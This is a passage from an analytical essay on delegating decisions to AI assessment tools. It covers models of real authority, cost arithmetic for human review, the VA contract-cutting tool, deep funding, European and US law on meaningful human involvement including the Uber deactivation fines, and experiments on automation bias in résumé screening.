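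Let p be the chance that the principal learns the facts, q the chance that the agent does, and B the value to her of her best project. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of B that she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead, which measures how far their aims agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

pB + (1 − p)qαB.

The first term covers the cases she decides, and the second covers those the agent decides in effect. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, she decides 10% of the time and the agent decides 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows anything and no project goes ahead.

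The formula also shows that she has less reason to investigate for herself when the agent is better informed and more trustworthy. Each increase in p is worth (1 − qα)B times that increase. This factor is 28% of B when q is 0.9 and α is 0.8, but only about 4% of B when both are 0.98.

This applies fairly directly to a membership officer using an assessment tool. If she investigates one file in ten and accepts the tool's answer on the rest, the tool has real authority over nine-tenths of the applications, even if the association's rules give her the final decision. Her inattention becomes more reasonable as the tool improves. In the model, a human agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction. Assessment software may be worse in this respect, because it commonly returns a score for every file, including those it has no good basis for judging.

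Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency, and a requirement that several superiors agree before anyone intervenes. Many admissions offices will be familiar with overload and urgency.

Recent papers extend the idea to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the sign-off. This could happen when a grant committee sees only the 30 proposals its tool ranks highest. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) considers who gains the authority that the reviewer loses. It argues that software, having no ambitions of its own, is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, the actions available to it and the data it relies on. That seems a better description than "the AI decides", and it can help an organisation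 identify who has power over the system's results.

The analogy is imperfect. One of the main benefits of delegation in the original model is that an agent whom nobody can overrule works harder to find things out, but software needs no such encouragement. A related effect may appear among the staff, however. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, summarises a model in which a firm holds back from delegating to an AI that performs better, because its employees would then put less effort into their own judgement. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. Of the 120 papers on AI and workplace design that Espinal Maya reviewed, only 14 had direct evidence on who should hold decision authority.

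In the 1997 model, the principal should also keep decisions in which she has a lot at stake and the agent's aims diverge from hers, as well as those she already knows well. The model also covers an intermediate case, "contingent delegation", in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him later at a cost. She will do so only when the loss exceeds that cost. Suppose that removing a wrongly admitted member takes a hearing and €2,000 of staff and legal time. Then every wrong admission that does less than €2,000 of damage will stand, even if the association discovers it. So it is better to estimate how much a decision would cost to reverse than to record only whether it can be reversed.

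Delegation can also be partial. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that the organisation combine the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. If the tool gives a grant proposal 80 points, the human assessors give it 60 and the tool's weight is a quarter, the proposal gets 65. The weight should depend mainly on the tool's tested record and the risk involved, and the AI's own stated confidence should not count as trust. In simulations, this adaptive policy did best under most conditions, though a simpler rule that quickly reverted to the validated process did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon tested the policy on simulated and historical market data, so its value for judging people is unproven. It also suits scores better than yes-or-no decisions such as admissions, where the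 outcome can't be a weighted average.

### When review is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from one wrong decision, r the cost of reviewing one case, e₀ the error rate without review and e₁ the error rate with it. Without review, the expected loss per case is Le₀. With review it is Le₁ + r. Review therefore pays when

L(e₀ − e₁) > r.

The error rate with review depends on the reviewers. If c is their catch rate and w their wrong reversal rate, then

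e₁ = e₀(1 − c) + (1 − e₀)w.

The first term is the errors reviewers miss and the second is the errors they create. At the association, e₀ is 8%. If each review costs €15, reviewing all 10,000 applications costs €150,000 a year. With a catch rate of 30% and a wrong reversal rate of 1%, reviewers correct 240 of the 800 errors and create 92 new ones, leaving 652 errors, 148 fewer than without review. The association pays about €1,014 for each error avoided, so the review is worthwhile only if an average error does more damage than that.

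With a catch rate of 10%, the reviewers correct 80 errors and still create 92, which leaves 812. The review would cost the association €150,000 and add 12 errors, so no value of L can justify it. The officer who investigates one file in ten has roughly the same catch rate. If she picks those files at random and accepts the tool's answer on the others, she can't catch more than about a tenth of the errors.

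Review reduces errors only if the ratio of the catch rate to the wrong reversal rate, c/w, is greater than (1 − e₀)/e₀, where e₀ is the error rate before review. The catch rate therefore has to be more than 11.5 times the wrong reversal rate when the error rate is 8%, and more than 49 times when it is 2%. An organisation that has measured neither the catch rate nor the wrong reversal rate cannot know whether its reviewers help, and measured catch rates often disappoint people who assumed that a second look must help.

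Choosing which files to review can matter as much as reviewing them well. The table uses a wrong reversal rate of 1% in every row. The last row is based on the assumption that 300 of the 800 errors are among the 1,000 applications nearest the cut-off.

| Files reviewed | Catch rate | Cost | Errors left | Cost per error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | €0 | 800 | – |
| All 10,000 | 30% | €150,000 | 652 | €1,014 |
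| All 10,000 | 10% | €150,000 | 812 | Review adds 12 errors |
| The 4,000 the tool would refuse | 30% | €60,000 | 716 | €714 |
| The 1,000 nearest the cut-off | 30% | €15,000 | 717 | €181 |

Reviewing only borderline cases would avoid nearly as many errors as reviewing all the refusals, at a quarter of the cost, but only if the errors cluster near the cut-off. An applicant who trained abroad under a scheme the form doesn't list might get a very low score, and then no reviewer would see her file. The association could test the assumption by having people judge a random sample of applications from across the range of scores.

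The formula omits several considerations. It uses one average loss, although a refusal that ends one applicant's career may only irritate another. It treats 100 errors spread across all applicants the same as 100 errors that fall on people from one country. It gives no value to a hearing that confirms a correct refusal, so anyone who believes that applicants have a claim to be heard will want more review than the formula implies. The result also depends on whose losses the organisation includes in L. Most of the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, so an association that included only its own losses would review too little.

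Officers also learn where the tool goes wrong by reading files, so a random sample may be worth reading even where review isn't worthwhile according to the test.

### Letting the system approve but never refuse

Averaging the losses from wrong refusals and wrong admissions hides a difference that could change which decisions people should review. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs an applicant €3,000 in lost work, while a wrong admission costs the association and its members' clients €500. Suppose also that reviewers correct 30% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly reverse 1% of the right ones. Reviewing the 4,000 refusals then lets in 120 qualified applicants, saving €360,000, and 36 unqualified ones, costing €18,000. The gain is €342,000, and the reviewers' work costs €60,000. Reviewing the 6,000 admissions removes 120 unqualified applicants, saving €60,000, but turns away 56 qualified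 ones, costing €168,000. The result is a net loss of €108,000 before paying the reviewers.

On these figures the association should let the tool admit applicants and send everyone else to an officer. In this arrangement, called one-sided delegation, the system may approve a case or queue it for a person, but it may never refuse one. This would reduce an officer's load from 40 files a day to 16. If the association kept the same staff hours, each file would get 30 minutes instead of 12.

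A stricter version comes from humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a small model meant to learn how people from different cultures judge who should get help first. The software ranks households and builds a queue within a budget, and a person then judges the cases and can veto the ranking. The software may not reject anyone on its own because of the harm done by an exclusion error, in which a household that qualifies for aid gets nothing. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households and missed 53% of those eligible in its rural evaluation. Older methods also miss many eligible households. Across 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, none had an exclusion error below 44%.

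The rule therefore rests on the view that taking aid from someone is serious enough that a human should do it and be available to explain it. It does not assume that people sort households accurately. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so the rule is a design principle with no field results to support it.

Under a one-sided rule, money or staff time may run out before officers reach every file in the queue. The remaining applicants have then in effect been refused because of their ranking, without anyone having to sign a refusal. The rule therefore needs a promise that somebody will open every queued file by a certain date. The officers also know that the tool would have refused every file in the queue, which may bias them against the applicants.

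The rule is plainly wrong for some decisions. If the association licensed surgeons, a wrong admission could kill someone, so it would make more sense to let the tool refuse provisionally and have people review every admission. One-sided delegation also works badly with a fixed budget, because each grant the tool approves leaves less money for the others and so contributes to refusals. The tool can rank grant proposals, but people have to decide on the whole set.

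### Approving the rules separately

Reviewing individual cases does not protect an organisation against a bad rule. Suppose somebody at the association raises the cut-off by two points, which moves 500 applicants from admission to refusal. An officer who reviews those files, but not the cut-off itself, will see 500 people who fall below it. She will have no error to correct, and her catch rate will look as good as before, even though the decision to raise the cut-off harmed the applicants.

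This is why rule decisions need their own human approval, separate from the approval of individual results and the decision to buy the tool. *The Authority Resolution Framework* identifies the objective, the permitted actions and the data, and these three make a reasonable list of what needs approval. At the association, they would be the criteria and weights, the power to admit without review, and the records the provider uses to train the tool. A new version of the software also needs approval, since it can change who falls below the cut-off even if nobody changes the cut-off itself.

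Before the committee votes, staff should run the proposed rule on last year's applications and show which results would change. The committee should then read some of those applications, because a foolish criterion is much easier to recognise when members can see a particular competent person it would have excluded. AI can help by drafting criteria and running these tests, but if it also supplies all the options, the committee is again limited to choosing among them.

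Instructions to a language model are rules too, even when they look like technical details. An engineer who writes "reject applications without sufficient experience" has set a rule and left the model to determine how much experience is sufficient.

### Two ways of dividing money with AI

One example of such an instruction comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, built an AI tool to find contracts the VA could cancel. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged.

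The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. According to ProPublica, the instructions were to cancel anything not "directly supporting patient care", and they were so unclear and conflicting that the model flagged internet service. It also misread the contracts' value, putting more than a thousand at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts in all.

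People reviewed the list before the VA cancelled contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review, and the VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But many people inside the department said they could not see who made the final decisions. In *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, Heckman (2026) reports that the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found the reviews rushed but generally in line with the requirements for ending contracts. A review process can meet those requirements and still give reviewers little chance to learn anything beyond what is on the list.

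The department also lost track of the results. It told Congress in May 2025 that it had terminated 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), the inspector general found that 78 of those had never ended and that the department had later reinstated another 11. The true total for the whole effort was 435 actions worth about $1.1 billion. Reversals also cost about $10.6 million in 117 settlements. These figures cover the wider contract-cutting effort, so they don't measure the damage done by the AI tool. The VA maintains that the cancellations had no negative effect on care.

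"Deep funding" is a method for dividing money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain network. It follows a suggestion by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel. Experts first judge a sample of cases. Competing AI models then propose an allocation for every case, and the model that best predicts the experts' judgements determines how the money is divided.

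*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a trial in late 2025 in which expert judges made about 700 comparisons between pairs of projects from a pool of 45, stating which was more valuable and by how much. Model builders submitted 30 entries. The organisers kept some comparisons back for the final ranking, so a builder could not win by fitting the published answers. The winning model's predictions then determined how the funds were divided.

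The two cases differ most in when people used their judgement. At the VA, one engineer wrote the rule, and staff received its output afterwards, under time pressure. In deep funding, experts made their judgements first, and these determined which model would have any influence. That order gives people authority over the rule without requiring them to read every case. The comparison is a little unfair to the VA, because it had 76,000 contracts and services to keep running, while the deep funding organisers were dividing grants among existing projects. Still, a contracting team could have judged 200 contracts by hand and checked the tool against them before it flagged the rest.

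Deep funding also contains a hidden decision about which projects to admit. For the next round, worth $350,000, the organisers used the winning model to choose 80 projects from a list of 201. They then checked those 80 by hand and removed 27 that broke the round's criteria, but they describe no such check on the 121 that the model had left out. This reverses one-sided delegation, because people reviewed the acceptances and software made the refusals. The model had won a contest at dividing money, and nobody had tested it at choosing which projects to admit. The organisers also had three people choose which expert judgements would count, and acknowledged that this group holds significant power.

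The jury is less reliable than the design suggests. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the jury's software, reports that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher, which limits how well any model could predict them. They also exaggerated differences. The median juror rated the better project five times as valuable as the other, but the ratio that best fitted all the judgements together was 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, and that judgement, combined with the other data, gave the first project roughly a quarter of all the funding. The juror could not see this consequence. In the later round, only about 20 people completed the whole process, despite wide publicity.

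To help jurors, the new software showed an AI recommendation beside each comparison, including a winner and a ratio. Jurors found it useful, and it may well have made their ratios more realistic. But showing the recommendation also weakens the method, because the jury's answers are supposed to test AI models independently, and a juror who has just seen one model's answer is no longer independent of it. If the association tried deep funding for its grants, the committee should record its own judgements on the sample before seeing any scores.

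## What the law counts as human involvement

In Europe and parts of the United States, the law limits when an organisation can leave a decision entirely to software. Whether those limits apply often depends on whether a person took part in the decision, and laws describe that person's role in different ways. An officer who confirms a refusal after a glance at the file might satisfy one law and breach another.

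The laws differ in which decisions they cover, what the person must do, and what happens to an organisation that breaks them. The table lists the main laws by date.

| Law | Decisions covered | The person's part | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Real influence on the result, unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
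| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, defined as having no meaningful human involvement | Intervening when the person assessed asks | February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions about people who work through digital platforms | Taking every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions in which technology replaces human judgement | Analysing the output, with authority to change the decision | January 2027 |
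| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Listed high-risk uses, whether or not a person decides | Monitoring the system, with the power to override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |

### Which decisions the laws cover

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Refusing someone membership of the invented association would very probably count if the association controls entry to a profession, but probably not if it is a hobby club.

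Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if she has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

The association would struggle to use either the consent exception or the contract exception. Consent must be free, and an applicant who needs membership to work can hardly refuse. For the contract exception, guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018 give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. It might need automation to draw up a shortlist because staff could not practically read them all. The association receives about 40 applications each working day, which a small team can read.

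The article's wording also covers favourable decisions, since admitting an applicant has a legal effect too. One-sided delegation therefore still needs an exception for the admissions that the tool makes alone. The practical risk is small, because applicants rarely complain about being admitted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone who was then refused a loan and asked how the score was calculated. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

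The judges worried that treating scoring as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the agency and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Their reasoning also applies beyond credit. A provider like pymetrics could itself be taking decisions under EU law if employers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection.

The judgment does not settle what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. A lender that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 surely does, but an employer that departs from it a third of the time may not. The score in the SCHUFA case also passed from one company to another, so there is some room to argue about whether the judgment applies to an association that runs the tool itself.

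The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, avoids this problem because its duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, regardless of who takes the decision. These uses include recruitment, the management of workers, admission to education and access to essential public benefits. McGinley (2026) reports in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* that the European Parliament voted to postpone these duties on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Under the resulting Regulation 2026/1744, they apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned.

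A provider can keep a system off the high-risk list if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score applicants do this.

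It is less clear whether the association's tool is on the list. The heading for employment includes "access to self-employment", which could cover membership if nobody is allowed to practise without it. An association that offers its members only a magazine and an annual conference would almost certainly not be covered, and a private body's scoring of research grants probably wouldn't be either. The GDPR could still apply to both, since it covers any organisation's use of personal data.

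The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through services such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, whether or not they are employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline has to rely on the GDPR for now.

Italy's Decree 179 of October 2026 makes a dismissal void if no human took the decision, but it does not cover the selection of candidates. This may be because cancelling a dismissal gives the worker her job back, while cancelling a rejection only gives the candidate another assessment. Still, employers probably use AI far more to sift applications than to dismiss staff, so the decree covers the rarer case. Rejected candidates in Italy keep their rights under Article 22.

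### What the person must do

Article 22 does not define human involvement, but the regulators' 2018 guidelines provide a test that still shapes European practice. Oversight has to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatically generated profile and have no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

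Australia's aged-care delegates would fail this test because they approve funding levels that they cannot change. A European government could still authorise such a system by law, if the law contained suitable safeguards. A membership officer who may overrule the tool but sees only a name and a score would also fail the test, because she lacks the data she needs to use that authority.

The officer who investigates one file in ten and accepts the tool's answer on the rest may well be meaningfully involved in the decisions she investigates, but the other nine-tenths are automated decisions issued in her name. Human involvement therefore has to be judged for each decision. The same process can produce both automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, as it did in the ICO's example of the red and green candidates.

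In Britain, Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. This power could give organisations clearer rules, but it would also let a minister lower the standard without a new act of Parliament.

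The ICO published draft guidance on these articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It applies to tools an organisation has bought as well as those it has built, so the association could not pass the question to its provider. The draft has chapters on what makes a decision "solely" automated and what counts as human intervention, and it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO plans to withdraw its older guidance once the new version is final.

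That older material is close to the European test. Reviewers have to weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider other factors as well as the system's input data.

California's privacy regulations contain probably the most usable definition. A business counts a decision as human only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis. The association could turn this into a checklist for each officer. (As a non-profit body it would probably not have to, because the regulations apply to businesses.)

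The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and the organisation that deploys it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

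Article 14 also names automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This duty is rather weak, since someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. A deployer could train every officer on automation bias, comply with the wording of the law and still end up with officers who approve everything.

The Platform Work Directive sets the strictest standard. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal and other retaliation for doing this work. Few laws on AI address the risk of retaliation. Officers at the association, for example, would soon stop overriding decisions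 if their managers treated each override as a mistake to explain.

The GDPR, the UK articles and California's regulations set no minimum time per file or minimum share of overrides. This is sensible, because an officer who agrees with the tool in 99% of cases may be carefully reviewing a very good tool's results, or approving them without checking. To tell which, a regulator has to look at things like how long she spent on the files, what information she opened, and whether she changed the result when the tool was wrong.

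### How a nominal reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Suppose the association lets its tool refuse 4,000 applicants a year with no human involvement. Article 22 applies, so the association needs an exception and has to offer safeguards. It then asks an officer to click "confirm" on each refusal, which takes ten seconds, or about 11 hours a year in total. The association can claim that a person made every decision and that Article 22 no longer applies.

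If the claim succeeded, the applicants would be worse off than before. They would lose the right to have a person intervene, even though the person involved had never looked at their files.

Regulators respond mainly by looking at what the reviewer does. Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and it should record how far people are involved and at what stage. The British definition also depends on what the reviewer does, so the officer's 11 hours would not count as meaningful involvement. This approach is right in principle but hard to enforce, because an investigator has to establish what happened inside the organisation, often years later, and an applicant cannot tell whether anybody read her file.

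Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself be the automated decision. An officer's click at the end then does not help the organisation, because the decision has already happened. An investigator would compare scores with results, which is much easier than finding out what an officer was thinking. If every applicant below the cut-off was refused, the officers evidently drew strongly on the score.

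American lawmakers have tended to change the wording instead. California's Senate Bill 947, on automated systems at work, distinguishes between employers that rely "solely" on a system and those that rely on it "primarily". An earlier Californian bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied primarily on a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information. An employer that added a nominal reviewer would therefore have avoided the prohibition but still had a duty to investigate.

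Connecticut's privacy law let consumers opt out of profiling only for "solely" automated decisions with significant effects. The legislature removed "solely" in 2025, so from July 2026 the right covers any automated decision with such effects. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in an important decision, which included many cases where a person made the final decision. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, regardless of who makes the final choice.

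Broader wording is harder to interpret. "Solely" is clear, even if organisations abuse it, but two honest managers could disagree about whether they rely "primarily" on a score they read alongside an interview. A broad law also imposes paperwork on organisations whose reviewers do their job well. SB 7's approach to this problem was reasonable, because its duty for the middle category was to do what a good reviewer does anyway.

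### What follows from a breach

Data protection authorities can fine an organisation that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop. The British limits are £17.5 million or 4%. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation. A deployer that neglects its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. California leaves enforcement of its rules on automated decisions to the state's privacy agency and attorney general, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under them.

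A fine goes to the state and does not reopen anyone's account. Italy's decree helps the worker more, because a void dismissal has no legal effect and she remains an employee. It also removes the employer's reason to leave the decision to the system, at least if she finds out that no person decided. The association might fear an equivalent rule for expelled members more than a fine. If a court declared 20 expulsions void, the association would have to take back 20 angry members and begin each case again.

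### Uber's automated deactivations

The most thorough test of these rules concerns Uber, which used software to close or suspend drivers' accounts. Closing an account is a membership decision that immediately stops the driver from earning fares. The dispute went to Dutch courts and the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

Several drivers, backed by a British union, sued Uber in the Amsterdam district court after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. In March 2021 the court rejected their argument that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber had explained that a specialist team investigated fraud alerts and that two members had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this as human involvement. It also considered a temporary block too brief to affect a driver significantly. In a parallel case against Ola, a rival service, the same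 court found that a decision had been automated, because software had deducted money from a driver's earnings.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber in April 2023, finding that the company had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Employees in Kraków had made the decisions remotely, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the reasoning behind them.

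The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a separate complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers and added to it in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL worked with its Dutch counterpart, which led the investigation and fined Uber three times. The first fine, in December 2023, was €10 million for failing to inform drivers. The second, in July 2024, was €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU. The third was €824,990,000, in a decision on automated deactivation dated 17 August 2026. Reuters describes it as the second-largest penalty under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

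The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers when they detected signs of possible fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to inflate the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Drivers with low customer ratings also lost access temporarily and, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. These incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. According to the CNIL's summary of the decision, there was no human intervention at all. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber did not tell drivers enough about the automation and has since stopped the violations.

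Uber strongly disagrees and has appealed, so there is no final judgment yet. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review. It also says that it never automated permanent deactivation. It considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

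The appeal may resolve the factual part of this dispute. If people did decide on the permanent deactivations, Uber should have records of who they were and what they looked at.

The disagreement over temporary suspensions is about law, and Uber can cite the district court's 2021 view in its support. The regulator has the better argument, because a driver who lives on each day's fares loses income from the first hour of a suspension, and a week without work is significant to him. The same objection would apply to an association that automatically suspended members whenever a client complained.

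The figure of 126 also helps Uber's case less than it appears to, because it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Still, critics of the fine have a point that its size reflects the company's 2025 turnover more than the harm to individual drivers, who receive none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

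For most organisations, the appeal court's 2023 judgment is more instructive than the record fine. The regulator's case against the association is that nobody intervened, a problem the association could easily avoid by employing officers. The company in the appeal case did have reviewers, and the judges still asked what those reviewers had contributed.

### Prohibition with exceptions or permission with safeguards

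The EU and Britain both allow some automated decisions and restrict others, but their default rules differ. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the association may not let software alone refuse an applicant unless it can show that an exception applies. The SCHUFA judgment confirmed that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects.

Britain replaced that model in February 2026. Under Articles 22A to 22D, the association may let software refuse applicants on almost any lawful basis, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

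The case for permitting automated decisions is that human reviewers can concentrate on the cases where people want them. If a tenth of the 4,000 refused applicants ask for a review, officers have 400 files to read and can spend ten times as long on each. Organisations also don't have to add reviewers to a system so accurate that the reviewers would create more errors than they corrected. And an organisation that may lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that a human decides by employing someone to click "confirm". It still has some reason to do so, because a sham reviewer would let it avoid the safeguards.

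The first argument for prohibition is that some people who are wrongly refused never ask for a review. Suppose that half of the 400 review requests come from people whom the tool wrongly refused. The tool wrongly refuses 400 applicants a year, so the other 200 never have their cases reviewed. They may not realise that software made the decision, or may assume that it was right. Safeguards also come too late for some decisions. An Uber driver who successfully contests a suspension has still lost income in the meantime. A prohibition also requires the organisation to justify automation before using it, rather than permitting it and leaving individuals to find the faults afterwards, one at a time.

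Prohibition seems better suited to decisions that take away something a person already depends on, such as a job, an account or a care package. Permission is easier to defend for first applications, particularly if the person can apply elsewhere or try again. Both systems use the cruder test of whether the effect is significant, and so cover a lost livelihood and a refused loan under the same article.

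In November 2025, the European Commission proposed bringing the GDPR closer to the British model as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, says the change would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, weakening it as a structural safeguard. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the change as a departure from the general ban. The Commission presents the package as simplification and says it does not intend to lower protection.

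The most important practical change is to the contract exception. At present, an organisation that relies on it has to show that automation is necessary, and the obvious objection is that staff could make the decision. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even if a person could also have made the decision. If membership is a contract, the association could then let its tool refuse applicants even when qualified officers were available to assess them. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, so the result would closely resemble British law.

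The member states, which negotiate through the Council, have been less enthusiastic. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that their first compromise dropped the weakening of Article 22. Part of it had returned by the draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). An explanatory recital in that draft again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, which is closer to the current law. But the recital keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation could still automate a decision when a human was available to make it, and this widens the main exception to the prohibition.

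The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, under the title *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main points as the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. It does not mention Article 22, so the June draft is a guide to what the member states want but may not match what they finally agreed.

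Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating. According to the privacy group noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards loosening EU digital rules in general, the centre-left wants to keep them as they are, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. A majority for changing Article 22 is therefore possible but far from certain.

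The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect. If the association operates in the EU, it needs either a valid exception for each refusal that software makes alone, or an officer who has read the file and could have decided otherwise.

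## What happens when people review AI assessments

An officer who has read the file and is free to decide otherwise may still accept a wrong recommendation, and experiments show that reviewers often do. They also reject many correct recommendations, though this receives less attention. Reviewers do best when they can examine the evidence themselves and are good at the task without help.

### Biased advice about equal candidates

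In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. Participants saw five résumés at a time and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men whose work histories a separate panel had rated about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one pair and one from the other.

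Participants judged the first set without AI. The other sets came with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates at the same rate as three real language models, or favoured non-White candidates at that rate. The severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

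| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates recommended | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did. When it was severely biased, they went against it in about one in ten cases for well-paid jobs and one in seven for poorly paid ones. A few of the differences between moderate bias and no bias could be due to chance, but those between severe bias and no bias are very unlikely to be.

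A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs still reduced the chance of a White majority by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. This second group may have resisted only the kind of bias they expected.

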